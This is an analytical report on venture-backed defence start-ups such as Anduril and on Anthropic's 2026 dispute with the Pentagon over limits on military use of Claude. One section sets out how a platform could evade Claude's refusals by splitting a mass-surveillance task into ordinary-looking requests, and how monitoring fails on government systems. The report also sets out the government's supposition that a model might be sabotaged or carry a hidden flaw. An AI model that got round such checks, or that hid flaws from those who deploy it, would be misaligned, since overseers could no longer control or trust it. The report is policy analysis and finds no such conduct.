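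Edward Snowden's disclosures, which began in June 2013, gave technology companies a reason to distance themselves from US security agencies. The documents showed that the NSA was collecting data from Google, Apple, Facebook and others under legal orders. That October, The Washington Post reported that the NSA had also tapped the links between data centres within Google's and Yahoo's networks without the companies' knowledge. Technology companies feared losing customers, especially abroad. Google and Yahoo encrypted those links, and in 2014 Apple changed the iPhone so that the company could no longer unlock customers' phones for the police.

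The NSA's former chief risk officer recalled a divide between how the agency viewed itself and how technology executives and engineers viewed it (CNAS, 2026). The divide took time to develop and to heal.

But these companies were mainly resisting demands for their customers' data, which is different from refusing to sell to the government. Amazon fought in court for the CIA's cloud contract while newspapers were publishing Snowden's files. Cloudera and other Hadoop companies kept selling to agencies, and Sqrrl even found that its founders' past at the NSA attracted customers.

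The clearest refusal of military work came in 2018, when Google gave up Project Maven after its staff protested. According to *"Cool Projects" or "Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?"* (Aiken, Kagan and Page, 2020), some Microsoft staff asked their company that year to withdraw its bid for a large Pentagon cloud contract. Microsoft kept its bid and won the contract the following year.

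Investors were probably more reluctant than founders. Venture capital firms had shown little interest in Palantir, and they had commercial reasons to avoid defence. Sales took years, the market had one main customer, and few defence start-ups had made their backers rich.

### How Anduril makes and sells its products

Palmer Luckey, who had sold his virtual-reality company Oculus to Facebook, started Anduril with a colleague from Oculus and three former Palantir employees. One of the three, Brian Schimpf, became chief executive. Another, Trae Stephens, was a partner at Founders Fund, the venture capital firm that Peter Thiel had co-founded.

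Most of Anduril's products run on software called Lattice. One of its first uses was in surveillance towers on the Mexican border. When a tower's radar detects movement, its camera turns towards it and a computer-vision program classifies the object as a person, a vehicle or an animal. If it is a person, Lattice puts a marker on a map and alerts a border agent, who no longer has to watch the screen all day.

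When Lattice combines data from several towers and a drone, it also has to determine whether two sensors have detected the same person or two different people. This is a form of entity resolution that uses position and speed instead of names and telephone numbers. The military version of Lattice can pass a target to a weapon, such as a small drone that rams other drones.

Anduril also makes hardware, including drones, uncrewed submarines and rugged servers for use outside data centres. SiliconANGLE (2026) described Anduril's new EagleEye headsets, which overlay data from Lattice on what soldiers see.

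Anduril's main argument to the Pentagon is that the company, rather than the government, should pay for development. Suppose a new drone costs $100 million to develop. Under a cost-plus contract with an 8 per cent fee, the government pays the contractor $108 million, even if the armed forces never order the drone. Anduril prefers to develop the drone with its investors' money and then sell it at a fixed price. If it made $100,000 on each drone, it would have to sell 1,000 to recover its development costs.

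Funding its own development gives the company good reasons to work quickly and drop a bad design early. But it also gives the company a strong reason to lobby for orders once it has spent the money, and the prices of its successful products have to cover the cost of its failures. The government sees less of the company's costs than under a cost-plus contract and usually gets fewer rights to the design.

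Anduril has not relied only on private money. *Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) gives its first government contract as a small Air Force research award in 2019. Sacra, an investment research site, says the first was a $12.5 million deal with the Marine Corps about a year after the company's founding. If Sacra is right, Anduril already had a military customer when it won the Air Force award, so the award did not bring it into defence work.

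Anduril then won larger contracts. Special Operations Command chose it over older contractors to run its defences against drones, in a deal that Sacra valued at $1 billion. Howell and colleagues counted at least $756 million in Anduril contracts up to 2023. In 2024 the Air Force picked Anduril and one other company over Boeing and Lockheed Martin to build uncrewed combat aircraft that will fly alongside its fighters.

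In 2025 Anduril took over Microsoft's troubled project to build headsets for the US Army. It also won a programme of record with the Australian navy, its first with a foreign government according to Washington Technology's *Anduril hauls in $5B for Series H round* (2026). In March 2026 the US Army gave Anduril an enterprise agreement like Palantir's, worth up to $20 billion over ten years.

### What investors are paying for

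Anduril's revenue doubled to about $2.2 billion in 2025. Its valuation has grown faster:

| Date | Event | Valuation |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Raised $2.5 billion | $30.5 billion |
| May 2026 | Raised $5 billion | $61 billion |
| July 2026 | Reported talks on another round | About $100 billion |
| October 2026 | Employees offered the chance to sell $1.3 billion of shares | $90 billion |

Mathews (2025) reported in *With massive funding round and $31 billion valuation* that Founders Fund put $1 billion into the first of these rounds. Thrive Capital and Andreessen Horowitz led the second, according to Chomsky in *Anduril raises $5 billion in Series H funding round*.

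The October figure comes from Dina (2026), in *Anduril tender values the company at $90bn, up from $61bn in May*. This kind of tender lets staff sell shares but brings the company no new money. The sale involved less than 2 per cent of the company, so the $90 billion figure applies the price of those shares to the whole of Anduril, which nobody has offered to buy for that sum.

In *Anduril in talks to raise funding at about $100 billion valuation*, Jeans and Wang (2026) noted that this valuation would rival that of Northrop Grumman or Lockheed Martin. But Lockheed Martin's annual sales are more than 30 times Anduril's. At a valuation of $90 billion, investors are paying about 40 times Anduril's 2025 revenue, which makes sense only if they expect the company to take a large share of the older contractors' business. Anduril is also spending heavily on factories and research, and expects an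 operating loss of about $1.2 billion in 2026, according to Sacra.

Anduril has had technical setbacks besides the security faults that the Army found in its prototype command network. In November 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that more than a dozen drone boats running Anduril's software had failed during a Navy exercise, that a ground test had damaged the engine of the company's combat aircraft, and that a test of an anti-drone system had started a 22-acre fire in Oregon. The newspaper also reported that Ukrainian troops had stopped using Anduril's Altius attack drones in 2024 because some had crashed or missed their targets.

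Anduril answered that failures are a normal part of developing weapons. This is a fair reply about the tests, since a company that never fails in testing is probably not testing hard enough. It is less convincing about Ukraine, because soldiers there were using the drones in combat and a company that promises finished products has to expect customers to judge them that way.

### What technical workers told researchers

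Soon after the protest at Google, Aiken and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) surveyed engineers, who should have been the most hostile to the Pentagon if Silicon Valley had turned against it. Between March and May 2020 they emailed about 4,000 people with AI skills who worked at American AI companies, and 160 replied.

The survey asked whether they felt generally positive, neutral or negative about doing AI work funded by the Pentagon. Of the 140 who answered, 38 per cent were positive, nearly 40 per cent neutral and fewer than a quarter negative. The reason to take part that they chose most often from a list was the chance to work on interesting problems. Their most common objection was discomfort with how the Pentagon might use the work.

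In an experiment, the researchers also gave each person one of five descriptions of a contract that their employer might bid for, and asked whether they would work on it. Of those shown a project to predict extreme weather for disaster relief in the United States, 86 per cent were willing, compared with 42 per cent of those shown a project to make American soldiers more effective with augmented-reality headsets, a product that Anduril now makes. Only about 20 people saw each of these two descriptions, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but the gap is large.

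RAND surveyed a larger group of 1,178 people between December 2020 and April 2021. They included engineers at three large Silicon Valley companies, engineers at defence contractors and graduates of leading computer science departments. RAND asked respondents how comfortable they were with different ways the military might use AI, which it described to them. These uses differed in their distance from the battlefield, the amount of destruction and the degree of human control.

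Most of the engineers surveyed were comfortable with many military uses of AI. About a third of those at the Silicon Valley companies were uncomfortable with lethal uses, according to the key findings reproduced in UNDEF's *La inteligencia artificial (IA) es clave para el ejército de EEUU*. Discomfort rose to 71 per cent for AI that could kill without supervision, according to CSET's comparison of the two surveys. Yet nearly 90 per cent thought military force was justified to defend the United States and its NATO allies, according to Edwards (2022), in *Study Finds No Unbridgeable Divide Between Pentagon, Silicon Valley*. Many engineers therefore supported national defence in principle but cared a great deal about what they themselves would build.

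Both surveys had very low response rates, 4 per cent for Georgetown's and 1.1 per cent for RAND's. CSET's later comparison gives different figures for its own survey, with 164 responses and a rate of 1.4 per cent. People with strong views may have been more likely to reply, or people who disliked the Pentagon may have deleted the email. Removing references to defence from Georgetown's invitation made no clear difference, which slightly reduces this concern.

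In early 2023 a Morning Consult poll of 441 American technology workers came closer to measuring change in attitudes to defence work. According to Axios' *New poll finds tech workers considering defense work amid layoffs* (2023), 34 per cent said they were more likely than a year earlier to apply their skills to military projects, and 48 per cent supported their employer considering contracts for battlefield technology. Technology companies had laid off more than 138,000 people that year, and some respondents gave money as a reason, so part of the change may have come from the job market. Axios did not report how many had become less likely to do such work.

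No one has surveyed similar workers with the same questions before and after the supposed change, so the size of any shift in opinion is unknown. The evidence that employers changed is better. Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, found that Google's staff seemed to have little leverage over its new Pentagon contract. Workers were still objecting, though. In February 2026 two coalitions that included employees of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI asked their companies to refuse the Pentagon unrestricted use of their AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* (2026).

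The managers who decide whether to bid were keener on defence work than the engineers. Bowne (2023) surveyed 111 decision-makers at AI companies for *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts*. 79 per cent of them agreed or strongly agreed that the Pentagon was an attractive customer, and only 11 per cent expressed any discomfort with lethal uses of their product. But fewer than 4 per cent thought it easy to enter the defence market, and 70 per cent preferred commercial contracting to the Pentagon's.

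Bowne worked for the Pentagon and told respondents so, and about three-quarters of them had already carried out a defence contract. The survey therefore probably missed many companies that wanted nothing to do with the military. It is still useful evidence about companies that do want military work, because even this mostly willing group found the process difficult.

### Why more companies entered the market

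Anduril was founded in 2017, and Shield AI, which makes software for flying drones without a pilot, in 2015. Both existed before Google's staff protested, and long before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The war may explain why investors later gave them so much money, but not why their founders chose defence.

The Pentagon had started to court such companies by then. In 2015 it opened the Defense Innovation Unit, with offices in Silicon Valley, to find commercial products and pay for prototypes through fast, flexible agreements. The unit's early effect on purchasing was small. Its director, Michael Brown, estimated in the 2021 article that it had affected "probably 1% to 2%" of Pentagon procurement. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, says that many claims about the technology's effectiveness remain untested.

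Among the possible causes of the growth in venture-backed defence companies, the evidence is strongest for the Air Force's small-business awards. These had long paid companies to work on problems the Air Force specified in detail, such as how to "Measure the Health of High Impedance Resistive Materials". In 2018 the Air Force added an "open" competition in which a company could propose anything it thought the Air Force might need. Winners got about $50,000 for three months' work, compared with $150,000 for nine months in the conventional competitions.

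Howell and colleagues compared companies just above the cutoff for an Air Force award with those just below it. Comparing all winners with all losers would be misleading, since better companies are more likely both to win and to succeed later. Three evaluators scored each proposal independently, and the budget determined how many the Air Force could fund. If it could afford 30 awards, the companies in 30th and 31st place would be nearly identical in quality, but only one would get the money. If companies just above the cutoff then do much better than those just below it, the award is the likely reason.

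The researchers applied this method to 2,283 companies that had applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won such an award before. They followed the results until early 2023:

| Later result | Effect of winning an open award | Effect of winning a conventional award |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon contract outside the small-business programme | 11.4 percentage points more likely | No positive effect |
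| Venture capital investment | 12 points more likely | No positive effect |
| Patent | 8.9 points more likely | No positive effect |
| Further small-business awards | No effect | More likely |

An extra 12 percentage points is a large increase, since only about one company in 15 in the sample later received venture capital. The authors think an open award lets a start-up show investors that a large military customer is interested. Conventional awards mostly led to more small-business awards, and policymakers had complained about companies that relied on such awards without ever selling a product.

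The study has limits. A later contract could be unrelated to the award, and a contract doesn't show that the product worked. One author was an Air Force officer and another an unpaid Pentagon adviser, though the method leaves little room for favouritism. More importantly here, every company in the sample had applied for an award, so all of them already wanted to work with the Air Force. The awards made it easier for these companies to succeed, but the study cannot show why they wanted to apply, or that reluctant companies changed their minds.

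Evidence for the wider political causes is weaker. The Watson Institute at Brown University, a critic of the new contractors, says that fears of an AI arms race with China and the use of drones and AI in Ukraine and Gaza fuelled Pentagon spending. That is plausible, since Ukraine's forces showed that cheap drones could destroy expensive tanks. In RAND's survey, more than three-quarters of each group of engineers also saw both China and Russia as serious threats.

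But these fears may mostly motivate people who were already willing to do Pentagon work. In the Georgetown survey, 40 per cent of those positive about such work said a greater foreign threat would make them more willing, compared with 9 per cent of those who were negative. Companies also have an interest in stressing the danger. *The War Over Defense Tech* (Glickman, 2025) describes an essay in which Shyam Sankar, a Palantir executive, says there is an "undeclared state of emergency" and calls for sweeping changes to defence purchasing.

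Palantir's success on the stock market may well have also encouraged investors to look for the next Palantir. Its shares began trading at $10 in September 2020 and passed $200 in November 2025, so its early backers made enormous profits. But this success cannot have started the boom, because the shares had fallen to about $6 at the end of 2022, when large sums were already going into defence start-ups.

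In April 2025 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to prefer commercial products and flexible agreements such as other transactions. In November Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, announced that a single official would run each group of related programmes, with more freedom to move money between them. That could help a start-up with a successful prototype get lasting funding sooner. These procurement reforms may explain some of the investment in 2026, but it is too early to tell whether they have changed who wins contracts.

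### How much money is involved?

Published totals for venture investment in defence companies differ by a factor of five:

| Period | Narrow count, reported by Tech Times | Broad count by PitchBook |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 to 2023 | – | About $100 billion over three years |
| 2024 | – | $27.2 billion |
| 2025 | $9.6 billion | $49.1 billion |
| January to May 2026 | $14.6 billion | – |

The narrow figures come from Tech Times' *Defense Tech Funding Smashes Records* (2026). PitchBook, which tracks private investment, includes many more businesses. Most of the difference comes from companies that sell to both civilian and military customers. If a satellite company that earns 90% of its revenue from telephone companies raises $1 billion, a broad count includes the whole sum, while a narrow one may leave it out.

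Counts also differ over whether to include foreign companies, loans and sales of existing shares, and whether to date a deal by its announcement or its completion. These differences probably explain why the Chinese financial site 中财网, in *Anduril拟以千亿估值融资 国防科技受追捧* (2026), put investment in the first half of 2026 at over $12 billion, less than Tech Times reported for the first five months. Both sources agree that by midsummer investment in 2026 had already passed the 2025 total. Combining figures from different counts into a longer series would create a false trend.

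The start-ups still account for a small share of what the Pentagon buys. The Pentagon committed about $445 billion to contracts in fiscal year 2024. Anduril's total revenue in 2025, not all of which came from the Pentagon, equalled about 0.5 per cent of that sum. Shield AI's 2025 revenue, roughly $300 million judging by the growth forecast it gave Fortune (2026), equalled less than 0.1 per cent.

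The share would be much larger if it included Palantir and SpaceX, which also began with venture money. Whether they still count as start-ups depends on the definition, and supporters and critics can each choose one that suits them. Investors in venture-backed defence companies are betting on future sales. Many of these companies will not earn enough to justify their valuations unless the Pentagon moves a great deal of spending away from older contractors.

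### Concentration and the revolving door

Most of the new money goes to a few companies. Anduril raised $5 billion, and Shield AI raised $1.5 billion in March at a valuation of $12.7 billion. Together, these two rounds equal about 45 per cent of the narrow total for the first five months of 2026. A boom in defence investment can therefore leave most small start-ups no better off.

Palantir and Anduril also overlap in ownership, since Thiel is a major backer of both, and they work together on the Army's new command network. If the Army came to rely on both companies, it would have two suppliers, but they would not be fully independent rivals.

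Defenders of the new companies reply that the old market was worse. By the Pentagon's count, the number of large aerospace and defence contractors fell from 51 in the 1990s to five by 2022. Howell and colleagues found that as the largest contractors merged, the quality of their innovation fell relative to other companies', even though their profits and assets grew. *What Silicon Valley Gets Wrong About National Security* (2026) includes the founders of Palantir and Anduril among those who complain that too much money still goes to these contractors and their old programmes.

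New companies still have too small a share of spending to dominate defence as a whole, and Anduril gave the Air Force a choice beyond Boeing and Lockheed Martin. This is a good argument for letting new companies compete, but a weaker one for long agreements with one supplier. The Army can order from Anduril under its enterprise agreement without holding a new competition each time, so a young company with a better drone may find it harder to win orders than under the old system.

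People also move between the Pentagon and the new companies. Michael Obadal, previously a senior employee at Anduril, became the Army's second-highest civilian official in 2025, and Senator Elizabeth Warren criticised his plan to keep his Anduril shares. In June 2025 the Army made Sankar and three other technology executives part-time lieutenant colonels to advise it on technology. In the other direction, Raj Shah, an early head of the Defense Innovation Unit, later co-founded a venture capital firm that invests in defence.

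Such people know both what soldiers need and what engineers can build, and the Pentagon has long lacked staff who know both. But an official who owns shares in a supplier, or hopes to work for one, has a reason to favour it. According to Dina, Schimpf responds that Anduril wins "based on the merits". Outsiders can check that claim when the company beats rivals in an open trial, as it did for the Air Force's combat aircraft, but not when an agency buys from it without a competition.

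The older contractors have the same problem on a larger scale. GAO found that in 2019 the 14 largest employed more than 1,700 people who had recently been senior or purchasing officials at the Pentagon. Lloyd Austin, President Biden's defense secretary, had sat on the board of Raytheon. The new companies adopted an existing practice, although they had presented themselves as a break from the old way of doing business.

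## Anthropic's contract terms and the Pentagon's response

Google withdrew from Project Maven in 2018 after its staff objected. Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, wanted to sell to the Pentagon and did, on condition that nobody used Claude for two purposes. In February 2026 it refused to drop those conditions. The Pentagon then declared the company a "supply chain risk", a label that Congress had created to keep saboteurs out of military systems.

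### How AI laboratories entered defence work

In January 2024 OpenAI removed a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy, though it still prohibited customers from using its models to develop weapons. That November Anthropic agreed with Palantir and Amazon to supply Claude to US intelligence and defence agencies. Claude ran inside Palantir's platform on Amazon's secure cloud, so Anthropic could reach agencies doing classified work through companies that already worked with those agencies. In December OpenAI announced that it would work with Anduril on defences against drones.

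In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon's AI office signed agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's xAI, each worth up to $200 million. Anthropic also obtained a top-secret clearance after an 18-month review, and built Claude Gov, a version of its models for national security work.

The fullest public account of the dispute is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), which sets out mostly undisputed facts. By January 2026, Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and even offensive cyber operations, but they had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a person making the decision.

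### Two conditions and a deadline

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for AI tools. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two.

Anthropic's reason for the ban on autonomous weapons was mainly technical, as it thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for a task in which a mistake could kill people. Its concern about surveillance was also legal, because it believed existing law did not anticipate what AI could do. An agency can lawfully buy many records from data brokers, for instance, but has never had enough analysts to read everyone's. A language model could go through them all, so "all lawful uses" might permit what Anthropic considered mass surveillance.

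The Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If so, the two bans would have had little practical effect, but the Pentagon objected to a supplier setting such limits at all. On 9 January Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, ordered officials to include "any lawful use" in every contract for AI services.

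Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said other suppliers would never hold a veto over the Pentagon. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act of 1950 to force it to supply Claude without restrictions.

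Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but said Anthropic could not "in good conscience" give it the access it wanted. He had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. He accused the company of trying to "strong-arm" the military into obeying its terms of service instead of the Constitution. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred all the military's contractors from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this would have stopped a company that sells boots to the Army from using Claude in its accounts department. The government later conceded that no statute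 authorised this ban.

### The Pentagon's reasons

The Pentagon made the designation under two laws. The first, from 2010, covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. The second, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, more broadly covers sabotage or manipulation by any person. Challenges under the two laws go to different courts, so Anthropic had to sue twice.

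Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic, gave the Pentagon's reasons in a four-page memo dated 2 March. He wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation, that its terms would constrain the Pentagon beyond what the law required, and that it had become "increasingly hostile" in the press. He also complained that Anthropic's leadership had questioned the use of Claude in an operation, although Amodei had already told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use.

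The evidence did not support the danger of sabotage during an operation, which would have been the best reason for the designation. Anthropic testified that it could not reach, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and the government offered no evidence to the contrary. Michael repeated the warning about sabotage in a court declaration on 17 March but left it out of the next one a week later.

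The government then argued that Anthropic might hide a flaw in a future model. This is possible in principle, because nobody can fully determine how a language model will behave by inspecting it, and tests can miss flaws. However, the Pentagon tests each new version of Claude and decides whether to install it. Models from OpenAI and Google carry the same risk, but the difference was that the Pentagon said it no longer trusted Anthropic.

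Michael's complaint about an "approval role" deserves more weight. He said that at a meeting in December, Anthropic told officials they would have to call the company for permission to make an exception to one of its bans. Lin found no evidence that the company had sought any say over operations beyond its usage policy. Still, the Pentagon had good reason to reject a requirement to call for permission, whether or not it trusted Anthropic, because officers defending a base against a swarm of drones could not wait for the company's answer.

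The Pentagon's conduct also cast doubt on how seriously it took the risk. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. Lin also thought it inconsistent to threaten to compel Anthropic's help as essential to national security and then call the company a danger to national security. This point is weaker, because a supplier can be both essential and unreliable. The email is harder to reconcile with the designation, especially since the government told the court that Anthropic might tamper with its models whatever the contract said.

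### What a usage policy can control

The same evidence that undermined the sabotage claim showed how little Anthropic could do to enforce its own terms. It limits the use of Claude in three ways, and all of them are weaker on the Pentagon's systems:

| Limit | Anthropic's commercial service | The Pentagon's systems |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Claude refuses some requests | Claude Gov can also refuse, but Anthropic adapts it for government work |
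| Monitoring | Software detects harmful use and can sometimes intervene | Software records risk scores that Anthropic cannot see, and cannot intervene |
| Usage policy | Customers agree not to use Claude for certain purposes | Platform suppliers agree to the terms, but Anthropic cannot see how the Pentagon uses Claude |

Claude's training is the only safeguard that can stop a forbidden request as it happens on the Pentagon's systems. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts, and Anthropic had to help fix the problem. But Claude can assess only the information it receives. If a platform asks it to summarise one person's purchases and travel, the request could be part of a lawful investigation of one suspect. The platform could send the same request for ten million people, and each copy would look just as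 ordinary, since Claude may have no way of knowing about the others.

Autonomous weapons raise a similar difficulty. Claude might rank a list of possible targets for an officer to check. If someone later changed the platform to send the top-ranked target straight to a drone, Claude could receive the same request and give the same answer.

A contract clause can cover the whole system, including parts the model has no access to. It binds officials and contractors, and an engineer asked to remove the officer's check can cite it. But Anthropic would probably learn of a breach only if someone told it. It could then sue or refuse to supply newer models, but it could not switch off the one already installed. A clause that let independent inspectors examine the platform's logs would be easier to enforce, though the Pentagon would have to give them access to classified operations.

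### Replacing Claude

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, within hours of the ban on Anthropic. In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei called the "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal "safety theater". Because he was criticising a competitor that had just won the business, the memo alone is not good evidence of how well OpenAI's protections work. Google also agreed to supply its technology on classified networks. Some OpenAI and Google employees nevertheless filed a brief supporting Anthropic, in their personal capacities.

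On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave officials 180 days, until 1 September, to remove Anthropic's products. Claude had been the first model of its kind on the Pentagon's classified networks. According to MeriTalk, Michael acknowledged that relying on a single provider had been a challenge, but he expected minimal disruption because the department was already adopting alternatives.

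Users inside the department were less optimistic. They told Capacity that replacing Claude could take up to 18 months, because they would have to retrain tools, rebuild connections to other software and test the results again. The war with Iran began the day after Trump's order, and the military kept using Claude in it, including with the Maven Smart System. Outlook Business' *A US judge has blocked the Pentagon’s designation of Anthropic* reported that a government lawyer said in August that the Pentagon intended to finish replacing Claude by 30 September. That would be a month past the deadline but much sooner than the users had feared.

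The more an agency had built Claude into its work, the harder it was to stop using it. The Office of Personnel Management, which was still testing Claude, stopped almost immediately, according to FedScoop. NASA said it would use the six-month phase-out.

### Two courts reach opposite conclusions

Lin provisionally blocked the government's actions on 26 March and ruled against most of them on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond. She also found that Anthropic did not meet the 2010 law's definition of a supply chain risk. She wrote that the law was aimed at covert sabotage, whereas Anthropic had stated its terms openly.

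Hegseth had also skipped steps that the law and the Pentagon's own rules required. He had to explain to Congress which less drastic measures he had considered, but his letters named none. The risk assessment should have come from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who was on one side of the negotiation, wrote it one working day after Hegseth had announced the result.

The Pentagon did better in the other case, where the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused on 8 April to suspend the designation under the 2018 law. The court thought that letting the Pentagon decide how to obtain AI during a war mattered more than the financial risk to one company. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

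On 25 September Rao and Judge Gregory Katsas upheld the designation, with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting. Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had sufficient grounds to consider continued use of Claude a risk the law covers, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* adds that he thought it was Hegseth's job to balance the risks of new technology.

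The courts could reach different results partly because the 2018 law does not require an "adversary". They also differed over how far judges should defer to the Pentagon, and over why it had acted. The government said it would have judged the risk the same if Anthropic had refused its terms without speaking publicly. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) put that view in its headline. But Lin pointed out that Michael's memo listed Anthropic's behaviour in the press among the things that had raised the risk.

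If both rulings stand, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for it, but contractors can use Claude for other customers. The government has appealed Lin's March order, and that appeal was on hold pending the D.C. Circuit's decision.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026), Frazier criticised the judges for relying on a dictionary for key parts of their ruling when Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat. In November, Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the full court would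 probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, although three cases are a small basis for a forecast.

### Who should set the limits?

The Pentagon's argument from democracy is serious, because voters can remove a president but did not elect Amodei. If ten suppliers each banned different uses, officers would have to remember which rules applied to which tool. A company could also change its rules when its management changed. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argued that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when a supplier of critical technology reserves control over lawful uses.

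Anthropic argues that a supplier knows its product's faults and may refuse to sell it for work it considers unsafe. An airline decides where to fly, but the manufacturer can still say that the aircraft is not fit to land on ice. The argument is stronger for autonomous weapons, where Anthropic was judging Claude's reliability, than for surveillance, where it was also judging what the law ought to forbid. Its technical knowledge gives it less authority there, although it is as free as anyone else to refuse to take part.

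The two arguments conflict less than they seem to. An elected government's right to set military policy lets it choose suppliers that accept its terms, but doesn't oblige a particular company to sell on those terms. Congress could settle the matter for every supplier by passing a law on either use, which would have more democratic authority than Hegseth's memo or Anthropic's usage policy.

Contractors quite often turn down government terms, and the usual result is that they lose the contract. When Google left Project Maven, the Pentagon did not try to stop its contractors from using Google's products. To exclude a company more widely, officials normally have to show something like fraud or a serious breach of contract, and give the company notice and a chance to reply. Lin stressed that the Pentagon was free to stop buying Claude.

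The government replied that ending its own purchases would not have been enough, because Claude could still reach it through subcontractors. This is a real problem when one company's model runs inside another's platform, but Lin noted that Michael's memo had not mentioned it and that ordinary procurement rules seemed to offer ways to address it. For example, the Pentagon could have told Palantir to use a different model in its Pentagon work.

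While Anthropic was the only supplier of such models on classified networks, the Pentagon could not easily find another, so a private company's terms came closer to being the veto that Hegseth complained of. This argument for drastic action became much weaker once OpenAI and Google had signed.

The designation also threatened Anthropic with a far greater loss than the contract, which was worth at most $200 million. The company estimated that the full set of restrictions would cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026, and more than 100 business customers contacted it with concerns. The government pointed out that Anthropic's revenue had kept growing, but Lin replied that the growth came after she had blocked the restrictions.

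Trade associations told the court that their members feared similar treatment without warning. Companies that depend on military orders may now accept terms they consider unsafe, while those that earn most of their money elsewhere may choose not to sell to the Pentagon.
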